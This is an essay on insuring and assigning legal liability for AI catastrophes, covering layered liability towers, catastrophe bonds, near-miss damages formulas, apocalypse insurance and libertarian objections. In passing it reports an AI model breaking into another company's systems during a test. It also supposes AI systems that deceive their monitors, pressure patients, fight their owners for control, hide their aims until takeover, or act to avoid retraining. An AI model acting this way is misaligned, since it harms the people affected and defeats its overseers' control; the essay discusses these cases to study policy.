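Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim this year. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect ten claims totaling $100 million, and reserves of $200 million would be enough in more than 99% of years. Now suppose all the businesses use the same AI model, and their risk comes from a single flaw that has a 1% chance of causing a claim at every business this year. The expected cost is still $100 million, but it now comes from a 1% chance of $10 billion in claims. To cover its claims in more than 99%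 of years, the insurer would need $10 billion in reserves, 50 times as much as before.

According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which arranged OpenAI's cover, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He said they could not afford one AI provider's mistake turning into 1,000 or 10,000 claims.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers refuse to cover customers for faults in somebody else's model until the insurers understand the risk better. AI companies also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. If a firm's insurer excluded faults in other companies' models, and the firm paid OpenAI $200,000 a year and lost $5 million because of a flaw in the model, it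 could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI and nothing from its insurer. People outside the contract never agreed to those terms, so they could still sue OpenAI for everything they lost.

The law is also unsettled. A federal law of 1996 mostly protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it may not protect AI companies, because their models help to create the content. When one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, the two companies had no contract setting out what OpenAI owed. Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing and a full log of what the AI had done, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its study. A cyber policy may cover only the actions of a "user", meaning an employee or contractor, and not those of an AI agent.

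Insurers also don't know how large a typical claim will be. CSIS lists AI losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund policy that an airline's chatbot made up, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The range is a bit misleading because the two cases have little in common, and insurers can't use any of the listed cases to estimate what a catastrophe would cost. Most insurers also can't test the most dangerous models. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

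The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They said existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expected a specialist market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. They are probably right about businesses such as a hotel or a builder. Trout and colleagues also think businesses using AI could buy billions in cover by 2030, if insurers cooperate on data and standards.

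But that would fall far short of the losses from a frontier developer's worst accident. Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could pay losses in the low tens of billions, though with strain, and that someone else has to cover anything much larger.

### How American reactor owners share the cost of an accident

The Price-Anderson Act is the usual model for paying for losses above the amount insurers will cover. It covers nuclear accidents in layers, each of which starts paying when the one below runs out.

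For the lowest layer, the owner of a nuclear plant pays an annual premium to American Nuclear Insurers, the pool described earlier, for $500 million of liability cover for each site. The requirement was $450 million until January 2024.

The next layer costs nothing until there is an accident. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all large reactors in the country share the excess equally, wherever the accident happened. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the most an owner can owe per reactor at about $158 million, or $165.9 million with a 5% surcharge. There are 95 reactors, so this layer can raise up to about $15.8 billion. With the first layer, the total comes to about $16.3 billion.

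For example, an accident that did $5 billion of damage would use up the $500 million policy and leave $4.5 billion for the reactor owners to divide. Each reactor's share would be about $47 million, so a company with 20 reactors would owe nearly $950 million for an accident at another company's plant.

The owners would pay in yearly instalments. In 2018, the yearly maximum was about $1.9 billion for 102 reactors, or a little under $19 million each. At that rate, an owner would need more than six years to pay its full share. Spreading the payments makes the bill easier to afford but could leave victims waiting.

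The government has not promised a particular sum for the top layer, though people often describe that layer as the government's. Owners owe nothing beyond the second layer. Congress would have to approve any further payment, and the act does not name a source for the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018). As of that year, no accident had cost more than the first layer covers, so the other two layers had not been tested.

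The second layer gives an owner only a weak reason to run its own plant carefully, because the owner of a reactor that melts down owes the same $47 million for it as is owed for every other reactor. Each owner could also owe $47 million for an accident at another owner's plant, which gives them all a reason to monitor one another, though the earlier history suggests that this liability alone did not persuade them to.

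The AI industry could afford the same arrangement. Ten developers would owe about $1.6 billion each to raise what 95 reactors can raise now. But CSIS points out that a reactor accident happens in one place, under one regulator, and nobody doubts which plant caused it. A flaw in an AI model could harm thousands of businesses around the world, and lawyers could argue for years about which losses came from the same flaw. The $16.3 billion limit is also small next to the worst AI accidents, since it would pay for about 5% of a $300 billion loss.

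### Who else could pay

Developers could obtain more cover by forming a mutual, an insurer they own jointly. Each member would pay premiums and might have to contribute more after a large accident, so members would want to inspect one another. But if ten members contributed equally, one that caused an accident would pay only a tenth of the cost through the mutual. Equal contributions would also be hard on start-ups, so members would have to agree on another basis, such as computing power. The main objection is that the members all build similar systems, so a single flaw might lead to claims against several of them at once. The mutual would then have to collect extra contributions from the companies facing those claims.

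Catastrophe bonds bring in money from investors outside the industry. In a proposal for AI Frontiers, Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil guess that these investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Investors usually want several times the expected loss on top of that for a risk they don't understand well, so Reti and Weil add four to six times 2% and estimate a yearly cost of 10% to 14% of the amount covered. At that cost, five developers each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think it could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if a law required it.

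Because the bond's investors bear the loss, the developer keeps a reason to be careful only if its yearly cost depends on its safety record. Reti and Weil would therefore add a surcharge based on an independent safety index, much as a company with a poor credit rating pays more to borrow. Nobody has built the index yet. The bond also needs a rule for when investors lose their money. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI getting hold of more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment, but that event and a catastrophe could each happen without the other. The bond could instead pay when the whole industry's AI losses pass some total, but then a careful developer's bond could pay out because of a careless rival.

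An AI catastrophe would probably also lower the price of technology shares, so investors could lose money on both the bond and the rest of their savings. Hurricane bonds are popular partly because hurricanes don't cause share prices to fall in this way. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology companies. They also argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would be a warning that AI was more dangerous than developers admit, though it might only mean that investors couldn't judge the risk. Trout and colleagues note that bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover even for cyberattacks, and that somebody still has to assess each developer, which is expensive.

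Shared residual liability would make the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer could not. Unlike reactor owners, the other developers would pay only after the responsible developer had spent everything it had, so the responsible developer would lose as much as it would today. The rule would give the others a strong reason to worry about the most reckless company. Trout and colleagues argue that developers already share a reputation, and that this rule would make them share debts too. The rule seems unfair to a careful company that had no say in what its rival did, and it could bankrupt that company too if the law set no limit. It would make more sense if developers also had a right to inspect each other, which they could get by joining a mutual.

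Governments can pay for losses that would ruin the whole industry. In 2024, Trout proposed requiring developers to buy a government indemnity, a promise to pay damages beyond what private insurance covers. Each developer would pay a fee in proportion to its risk, which would give it a reason to reduce that risk before anything went wrong. Taxpayers would bear any loss that the fees did not cover.

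To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including some from the developers. Each expert would estimate the risk and predict the others' answers. The government would pay a bonus for answers that were more common than the group had predicted. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly. Trout proposes spending the fees on safety research.

It is a clever way to use what developers know, but the experts' estimates could still be wrong. For a $100 billion indemnity, the average cost to the government is $100 million a year if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and $1 billion if it is 1%. The experts might easily disagree by that much. Developers would also gain a lot by persuading the government to use the lower number.

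The government could instead back the insurers, as it does for terrorism. Trout and colleagues estimate the lives and property lost in the September 2001 attacks at about $56 billion in today's money, and the total economic damage at about $150 billion. Insurers then rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies. Banks would not lend on buildings without the cover, so major construction projects stopped, and airlines could not fly until the government stepped in. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 so that insurers would sell the cover again.

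Under the act as Congress renewed it in 2019, an insurer first pays claims up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the types of insurance the act covers. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until the national total reaches $100 billion in a year. For example, an insurer with $10 billion of such premiums and $12 billion of claims would pay the first $2 billion and a fifth of the remaining $10 billion, or $4 billion in all. The government would pay the other $8 billion. It charges nothing in advance, but it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policyholders.

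Trout and colleagues call the terrorism scheme a subsidy and cite evidence that it has made people less careful. If Congress copied it for AI, insurers would still have some reason to check developers, but would lose most of it once claims passed the deductible. CSIS prefers Price-Anderson's order, in which the industry's own money is used before the government's. It also wants Congress to prepare the backstop now, activate it only once there is better data, and define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe. Leaving that definition to the courts can lead to long disputes. Merck and its insurers argued until January 2024 about whether the 2017 NotPetya attack was an act of war.

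A free backstop may still be better than none. Developers know that governments usually help after a disaster, so they already have some of the benefit of a guarantee. If the government offered the guarantee openly, it could ask for something in return, such as fees or better security. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could also give insurers summaries of its secret tests of how well AI models help people make weapons.

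### A $300 billion loss

Suppose one of ten frontier developers causes $300 billion of harm and has $50 billion to pay damages. If it had only as much insurance as OpenAI's reported $300 million, the victims would get $50.3 billion and bear the other $249.7 billion themselves.

Suppose the law stacks all these arrangements into what insurers call a tower. The developer has the earlier $10 billion policy and pays the first $500 million of any loss. Above that, it has $5 billion of catastrophe bonds, the most Reti and Weil expect within years. A mutual charges all ten developers $5 billion each after an accident. The developer responsible then must hand over everything it has left, and the other nine owe up to $10 billion more each in shared residual liability. The government pays the rest. No country has such a scheme, and these amounts are illustrative.

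| Layer, from the bottom up | Who pays | Amount | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductible | The developer responsible | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Private policy | Insurers | $9.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| Mutual | All ten developers, $5 billion each | $50 billion | $65 billion |
| Remaining assets | The developer responsible | $44.5 billion | $109.5 billion |
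| Shared residual liability | The other nine, $10 billion each | $90 billion | $199.5 billion |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers, less any fees collected | $100.5 billion | $300 billion |

The victims would receive full compensation. The developer responsible would lose its $50 billion, as it would have anyway. Its nine rivals would pay the most, $135 billion between them. Private insurers and bond investors would pay less than 5% of the total.

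The tower also changes how much a developer gains by being careful. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of this accident each year, and a safety programme would halve it. The programme would prevent $150 million of expected harm a year. Without the tower, the developer would save $25 million, because it would be less likely to lose its $50 billion. With the tower, it would save about $7 million more if insurers and investors cut their prices in line with the risk, and another $50 million if the government charged a fee like Trout's. The total would be about $82 million, or 55% of the harm prevented, compared with 17% without the tower.

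Its rivals would share the remaining $67.5 million a year, or $7.5 million each, and could insist on the programme through the mutual. If the government charged nothing for its backstop, the developer itself would save only $32 million, so the fee affects its incentives more than the private insurance and the bonds combined.

The weakest part of the tower is the $135 billion from the other nine developers. Alphabet or Microsoft could pay its $15 billion share, particularly if it could spread the payments over six years like reactor owners. A start-up might not be able to, and it would be trying to raise the money just when investors had become afraid of AI. If three of the nine went bankrupt and paid nothing, the government's bill would rise by $45 billion to $145.5 billion.

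The surviving developers would then have no tower. The bond money would be gone, the mutual would need refilling, and insurers might refuse to sell new policies. If the law required cover as a condition of operating, the other developers would have to stop until they could replace it, as airlines did in 2001. That might be sensible after a $300 billion accident, since their systems might have the same flaw. But hospitals and banks that relied on their models would have to stop using them, so a government would face great pressure to waive the rule.

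## What can insurance do about a disaster that leaves nobody to pay or be paid?

An insurer could sell cover against human extinction for almost nothing. If an AI killed everybody, nobody would remain to make a claim or to pay one. The expected payout is zero whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in two, and the insurer needs no reserves. A reckless developer would pay the same premium as a careful one, so a law requiring this cover would achieve nothing. A government backstop wouldn't help, because no government would remain to pay.

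Weil puts extinction in a wider group of harms that nobody can in practice compensate, including disasters that stop the courts from working and those that cost more than the company and its insurers have. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Weil gave the example of an AI that kills a million people. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, which would put the damage at $10 trillion, or 500 times the $20 billion that Trout thinks insurers could cover for one company.

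In 2024 Anthropic urged California lawmakers to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they cause instead of enforcing safety rules beforehand. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, objected that nobody can sue a company after an extinction, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI.

The money would have to change hands before the disaster. Hanson and Weil would make developers pay when an AI causes a small accident that resembles a disaster. Nate Soares, president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could kill everyone, would make them pay before anything goes wrong.

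### Hanson's formula for near misses

For "foom" to end in extinction, a lot has to go wrong together. An AI has to find a secret and enormous improvement to itself, its goals have to change, and its owners have to miss this until they can no longer stop it. Hanson therefore expects many near misses for every catastrophe. An AI might try to hide its plans and fail, for example, or escape its owners without being able to do much damage. In his 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, he proposed damages that rise steeply as an accident gets closer to the worst case:

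*D = (M + H) × Fᴺ*

*D* is what the AI's owner must pay, and *H* is the harm the victims suffered. Lawmakers would choose *M*, which is more than zero, and *F*, which is more than one. *N* is the number of these eight conditions that helped cause the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deliberately deceived people, had owners who monitored it negligently, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property.

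Suppose *M* and *H* are $10 million each and *F* is 3. An accident that met none of the conditions would cost the owner $20 million. If it met four, the owner would owe 81 times as much, or $1.62 billion, and if it met all eight, about $131 billion. *M* matters when an AI does something alarming but hurts hardly anyone. If such an accident met four conditions, the owner would still owe about $810 million.

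Hanson worries less than many people about AI killing everyone, and wanted a rule that would be worth having whether the danger is large or small. If accidents like these never happen, the formula costs developers almost nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known believer in foom, thought the rule might help if countries enforced it worldwide.

But frontier models now commonly meet two of the conditions, acting as agents and doing a wide range of tasks, so *N* would be at least 2 for many everyday mistakes. With the same *M* and *F*, a customer service agent that wrongly refused an $800 refund could cost its owner $90 million. Lawmakers could fix this by choosing a much smaller *M* or dropping those two conditions.

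Other conditions are easy to dispute. After the break-in by OpenAI's model, Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing. If a court took that as the harm and counted only the two ordinary conditions, OpenAI would owe $990 million. If the court also found that OpenAI had monitored the model negligently and that the model had stolen property, it would owe $8.9 billion. Weil told Filan that Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but that most of the conditions are matters of degree and there is no obvious reason to weight them equally.

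Hanson would require developers to insure against the damages the formula produces, but in the example these come to $14.6 billion at six conditions and $43.7 billion at seven, which is more than Trout thinks insurers would cover. In 2024 Hanson added that most of the money should go to a wider group than the victims. That seems sensible, since people might otherwise try to get hurt by an AI to collect a billion dollars.

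### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Weil would also charge for near misses, but would base the charge on the size of the risk. Weil would use punitive damages, which courts sometimes award on top of compensation, to make a developer pay for the catastrophe its system could have caused.

In Weil's main example, an AI running a clinical trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it tricks or pressures patients into joining. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, for a total of $10 million in compensation. The AI also deceived the system monitoring it, which suggests it could have done something much worse. If the jury decides that releasing the AI created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm was $2 billion, and each patient would get another $20 million.

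Some victims' injuries have more to do with the catastrophe than others. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one victim's share, which in simpler letters is:

*S = U × (C ÷ T) × (E ÷ A)*

*U* is the expected harm from disasters too big to compensate, *C* is this victim's compensation and *T* is the total for all victims. *E* measures how much the precautions that would have protected this victim would also have reduced the risk of disaster. If those precautions would have halved the victim's expected harm, *E* is 1 if they would also have halved the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they would have reduced the risk by only 10%. *A* is the average of *E* over all the victims.

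Suppose the AI deceived 50 of the patients and miscalculated the dose for the other 50, with *E* at 1 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. The average is 0.6, so each deceived patient would get about $33 million in punitive damages and each of the others about $7 million, and the total would still be $2 billion. A developer that prevented half the injuries without making a disaster less likely would still owe $2 billion, so it would gain much more by reducing the risk of a disaster.

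This approach depends on estimating the chance of disaster, which Weil wants safety researchers to do by testing each way a system might cause one. One set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is able to cause a disaster in that way, and another the chance that it would do so if able. If the first is 2% and the second is 10%, the chance of disaster by that route is 0.2%. Adding up the chances for each route gives a minimum, since testers won't think of every route.

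The jury would have to decide how dangerous a reasonable developer would have estimated the system to be when training or releasing it. It could not rely on what people knew after the accident, because by then the developer would probably have withdrawn the system, leaving almost no danger, while the accident might make the system look more dangerous than anyone could have known.

Each side would bring its own experts, whose estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. Punitive damages would be $200 million if the jury put the risk at 0.02%, and $20 billion if it put the risk at 2%. Weil thinks rough estimates are good enough as long as juries don't mostly err in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. This reasoning works better with many cases than with one or two. Weil also argues that every safety policy rests on some estimate of the risk,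 and that a regulator would have to make that estimate earlier than a jury, before the system had failed.

American law would have to change first. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court limits how far they can exceed compensation. In the clinical trial they would be 200 times the compensation. Weil doesn't expect judges to abandon these rules and relies mainly on legislatures to change them, though a new law might still face a constitutional challenge. Some states, including New York and California, also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages. Unless those states lifted the ban, insurers there would have little reason to charge a developer more for risking a catastrophe.

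### Disasters that give no warning

A charge for near misses works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose the clinical-trial AI had only a 10% chance of causing an accident that led to a lawsuit. Before releasing it, the developer would expect to pay a tenth of $2 billion, or $200 million, for a risk that costs society $2 billion. To correct this, the court would have to award $20 billion, about the most insurers could cover.

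Weil estimates that punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only up to ten times that loss if there are ten. If the largest insurable loss is $20 billion, those limits are $20 trillion and $200 billion. At $10 million for each of about 8 billion lives, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, so punitive damages could deal with it only if there were four million near misses for each extinction.

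Nobody knows the real ratio, but recent forecasts allow a rough estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts in May and June. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people by then at 5% if AI advances rapidly and 1% if it advances slowly. The smaller event is therefore about 12 times as likely as the catastrophe in the fast case and 62 times in the slow one. The comparison is crude, because there could be several of the smaller events, many useful near misses would be smaller still, and some accidents would have nothing in common with a catastrophe. But it suggests that a thousand to one is optimistic for accidents of that size.

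The most dangerous AI systems might behave well until they could succeed in taking control, and so give no warning. Weil replies that some systems would act too early, perhaps because they had narrow goals or because retraining might change their goals if they waited. A failed attempt would harm a few people, who could then sue. Expecting such lawsuits would be enough to influence developers.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. If they trained a system never to lie to patients, they would face no lawsuit or punitive damages, even if the system would still lie when the stakes were higher. Weil acknowledges this problem and says that if near misses prove rare, governments may need to approve systems before release, as they do with drugs.

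### Apocalypse insurance

In a 2023 essay, Soares argued that developers should pay "apocalypse insurance" to everyone whose life they put at risk, immediately and in cash or something else of value. This answer to the puzzle does not depend on a warning. He describes it as a trade. An airline that flies over your house puts you in a tiny amount of danger, and in principle you would accept that danger for some small sum. If the airline can pay everybody that much and still make a profit, everyone is better off. If it can't, the flight isn't worth the risk.

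Soares would charge each developer a premium equal to its chance of destroying the world multiplied by the value of everything that people could ever do in the universe. Developers could borrow against the wealth they expected to create if they succeeded. The payment is closer to a fee than to insurance, because nobody pools risk or pays out later.

A fee for extinction risk gives a developer a much stronger financial reason to be careful than an ordinary policy does, provided the fee rises and falls with the risk. In the earlier example, halving the chance of a large accident saved a developer $25 million on a $10 billion policy, while a similar reduction in the chance of extinction could lower the fee by billions.

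A commenter on the essay roughly estimated the total, starting from a forecast of a 0.38% chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100. The commenter valued the world at 20 years of its output, much as an investor might value a company at 20 times its annual profit. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) puts world output in 2023 at $107.3 trillion, so 20 years of it comes to about $2.1 quadrillion. Multiplying that by 0.38% gives $8.2 trillion, or about $106 billion a year if split equally over the 77 years to 2100. That is about $13 a year for each person alive.

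The commenter called this a vast underestimate, because it ignores the value of people's lives apart from what they produce. At $10 million a life, the same 0.38% would cost about $4 trillion a year, or nearly $500 a person.

### How the price changes with newer forecasts

The 0.38% figure comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives it as the median forecast of the 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events. The median for AI experts was 3%. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later compared the participants' short-term predictions with what happened and found that they had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. The superforecasters may still be right about extinction,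 but this is a reason to be wary of their lower estimate.

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models. Their median was 10%, and nine-tenths of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 100%. The models learned from what people write, so their agreement isn't much evidence about the true risk.

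Experts in the 2026 survey estimated the chance that more than 10% of people would die by 2100, rather than the chance of extinction. The median estimate was 2% if AI advances slowly and 10% if it advances rapidly. Experts in the 2022 tournament thought extinction was about a quarter as likely as a catastrophe of that size. If the same ratio holds, the new forecasts would imply an extinction risk of roughly 0.5% to 2.5%.

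The table repeats the commenter's calculation with 2025 output of $118.4 trillion and 74 annual instalments, from 2027 to 2100. Neither the survey of researchers nor the question put to the language models set a deadline, so treating the answers as forecasts for 2100 is a simplification.

| Whose estimate | Risk | Cost per year | Cost per year for each person alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | $120 billion | $15 |
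| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | $960 billion | $120 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | $1.6 trillion | $200 |
| Language models, 2026 (median) | 10% | $3.2 trillion | $400 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (mean) | 16.2% | $5.2 trillion | $650 |

Spreading the payments to 2100 also understates the price if the danger comes soon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in 2026 that the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% without giving a date. Paying for a 10% risk over ten years would cost developers about $24 trillion a year, a fifth of the world's output.

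### Could developers afford it?

In 2023 AI companies could not plausibly have paid $100 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue that year was $41 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it was selling at a rate of about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI told investors in October that its rate was $50 billion a year. At these rates, the two companies together could pay $120 billion a year only by giving up more than nine-tenths of their revenue.

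These rates are projected from a short period of fast growth. Actual third-quarter revenue was lower, at about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That comes to $108 billion a year, though the two companies count some sales differently. Both also have large spending commitments already, and Anthropic alone has promised to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing.

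Google, Meta, the Chinese labs and others would owe part of the bill, since it would cover the risk from every developer. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If growth like that continued for another year or two, the industry could probably afford the superforecasters' price. Revenue would have to triple about three more times before the industry could come close to paying the $3.2 trillion price for a 10% risk.

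Soares would not regard an unaffordable price as a flaw. If developers can't compensate people for the danger, in his view they should stop.

### Who would set the price?

People disagree too much about the probability of such a disaster for the price of insuring against it to be obvious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to resolve this disagreement by bringing together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe that ended humanity or its prospects by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group's estimate changed much after long discussion. On the commenter's method, the price would be $38 billion a year using the sceptics' figure and $6.4 trillion using the worried group's, so developers would have a strong financial incentive to hire sceptics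 to estimate the risk.

Soares suggested that large prediction markets, where people bet real money on events, might supply the estimate. But someone who bets on extinction and wins can't collect. A sceptic could instead pay a worried person now, and the worried person would pay back more later if the world survives. Somebody who thought there was a 50% chance of extinction within ten years might accept $100 today and promise $200 in ten years. The terms of such bets depend partly on people's beliefs, but also on how badly they need money now and whether they can be trusted to repay it.

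An ordinary insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, which gives it a reason to estimate accurately. Apocalypse insurance provides no such incentive. A forecaster who tells a developer that the risk is 0.1% when it is really 10% will never have to pay for the mistake. The forecast will seem right unless the disaster happens, and then nobody will be left to check it. Near-miss damages provide a better incentive, because the accidents that trigger them happen while somebody can still pay.

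The fee would also have to vary with each developer's risk, or it would give developers no reason to be careful. Weil has argued against a simple tax on AI for this reason. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two models of the same size can pose very different dangers. Suppose one developer accounts for a fifth of the risk in the $120 billion case. If it halved that risk, it should save about $12 billion a year, but only if somebody could measure the improvement.

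The calculation also has an odd result for small risks. By the commenter's reckoning, anybody with more than a one in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year. This might bankrupt a biology laboratory over a danger that no one could detect. Perhaps the laboratory's actual chance is far smaller, but that would be hard to prove.

### People who would refuse to sell

Some people would not accept any price for a risk of death. Another reader of the essay would take a 16% risk of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if already worth $50 million, because more money would add little to an already comfortable life. If everyone had to agree, one rich person's refusal could stop the whole industry.

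The $10 million figure for a life comes from how much people want for accepting tiny dangers, so it is much less useful for large ones. It implies a payment of about $10 for a one in a million chance of death, which most people would probably accept. For a 16% chance it implies $1.6 million, but many people who would happily take the $10 would refuse that, so the payment should grow faster than the risk. If a government set the price instead of letting people refuse, the payment would be compensation for a danger they hadn't agreed to, and whether that is enough is partly a question about rights.

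The sum should also account for AI's benefits. Someone with a fatal illness that AI might cure could accept more risk for less money than a healthy person would. The commenter worried that a fee too high to pay might block a technology with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of making it wonderful forever. Soares's trade could in principle account for these differences, because people who expected large benefits would ask for less money, but a single worldwide price could not.

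### Paying with the future

A developer short of cash might offer people a share in the future instead. The commenter imagined OpenAI announcing that it would keep 10% of the universe and leave 90% to everybody else, then settling its insurance bill by keeping only 9%. OpenAI would have given up nothing it owned and would be no more careful than before, even though 1% of the universe is worth far more than $100 billion.

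Soares saw part of this problem when he wrote that the universe isn't the developers' to give away. He also asked whether a developer should be able to borrow against all the value its AI might create, or only the part the world would not otherwise get. If a safer group would produce the same benefits two years later, the reckless developer has only two years of benefits to offer.

Requiring payment in things that already have a price would mostly close the loophole. A tenth of Anthropic's shares at its November valuation would be worth more than $140 billion, enough to cover a full year of the superforecasters' price for the whole industry. Giving up real shares would hurt the present owners, and the recipients could sell the shares the next day. Money borrowed from banks would also be real, but banks would not charge extra for the risk of extinction, because they would lose no more on a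 loan to the company responsible than on a loan to anyone else.

People who haven't been born yet are harder to include. A fund could save money for them, but if humanity went extinct, they would never exist and the fund would have nobody to pay. The same problem made extinction cover so cheap. Paying in advance solves it for people alive today because they can spend the money whatever happens later. If future people's lives count, leaving them out makes the price much too low, but including them could make it so high that nobody could afford to take any risk of extinction. Soares listed this as an open question.

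When the commenter called the proposal underspecified, Soares agreed. He had not meant to recommend a particular scheme and doubted that the world could organize one. He was arguing that someone who gambles with other people's lives and property owes them something even if the gamble succeeds, and that if losing would kill them all, they can only be paid beforehand.

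## Is it a wrong to impose a risk one cannot pay for?

Economists favour mandatory insurance because companies that cannot pay for a disaster take too little care. That argument won't persuade someone who thinks the state has no business making people careful. Libertarians hold that force is justified only against those who violate somebody else's person or property. Many sum this up as the non-aggression principle, which forbids anyone to start using or threatening force. By that standard, fining a developer for having no insurance would be aggression unless running the risk without cover already violates other people's rights. If it does, requiring cover is justified in the same way as forbidding burglary.

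### Theft with extra steps

Soares argues that it is. His example is a factory owner who fills the neighbours' air with lead dust. A libertarian can let the factory run as long as the owner pays for the harm, and if the bill is large enough, the owner will switch to another metal or contain the dust. But this works only if the owner can pay. An owner with neither the money nor insurance keeps the profits if things go well and leaves the neighbours with the losses if they don't. Soares calls this "theft with extra steps", and concludes that whatever stops thieves, whether a state or a private agreement, should stop such people too. He applies the same reasoning to the risk of extinction, proposing payment in advance because nobody would survive to claim for the loss.

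The $50 billion firm with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm could pay for only 5% of that harm, so in a sense it takes the rest from people without asking them. But 99 times out of 100 there is no accident and everybody keeps their property. Soares has to show that the firm wronged people even in those cases, and he describes imposing the risk as an indirect and probabilistic kind of theft.

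A firm that imposes a risk it cannot pay for may do wrong even if no one is harmed. Similarly, a clerk who takes $1,000 from the till, bets it, wins and puts it back has still stolen it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the clerk took the money, while the firm takes nothing unless an accident happens.

### Rothbard's overt act

Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted private firms to replace the state, thought that a risk alone never justified force. *The Right to Self-Defense*, a chapter of his book *The Ethics of Liberty* republished in Mises Daily, allows force only against an actual invasion of someone's person or property, or a threat that is "palpable, immediate, and direct". He worried that a looser rule would justify laws like Prohibition, whose campaigners argued that banning alcohol protected everyone else because drinkers commit more crimes. The same reasoning would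 let a government make people take vitamins if a lack of them made people irritable and irritable people committed more crimes.

In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, another chapter, published by Mises Daily, Rothbard adds that a state could lock up teenagers from whichever group had the highest crime rate and compensate them with good food and playgrounds. He doesn't object to insurance that people buy voluntarily.

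Rothbard also argues, in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), that the law cannot reduce total risk, only move it from one person to another. If you may not use force until somebody attacks you, you are in more danger from attackers but less from nervous strangers who might shoot you in supposed self-defence. That is plausible for guns, but it looks wrong for industrial accidents, since pollution fell in Texas after the state made oil producers show that they could pay for it. Rothbard would reply that risk is subjective, so nobody can add up different people's risks, but leaks are not subjective and inspectors can count them.

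Once harm has happened, Rothbard would make people pay for what they cause even if they were careful. But victims would have to prove the cause beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. He also thinks an employer should not have to pay for harm its employees do, because only individuals act, not corporations. Victims of an AI accident might therefore have to sue particular engineers or executives, who have far less money than the company. Rothbard's rules would probably leave more victims unpaid than present law does.

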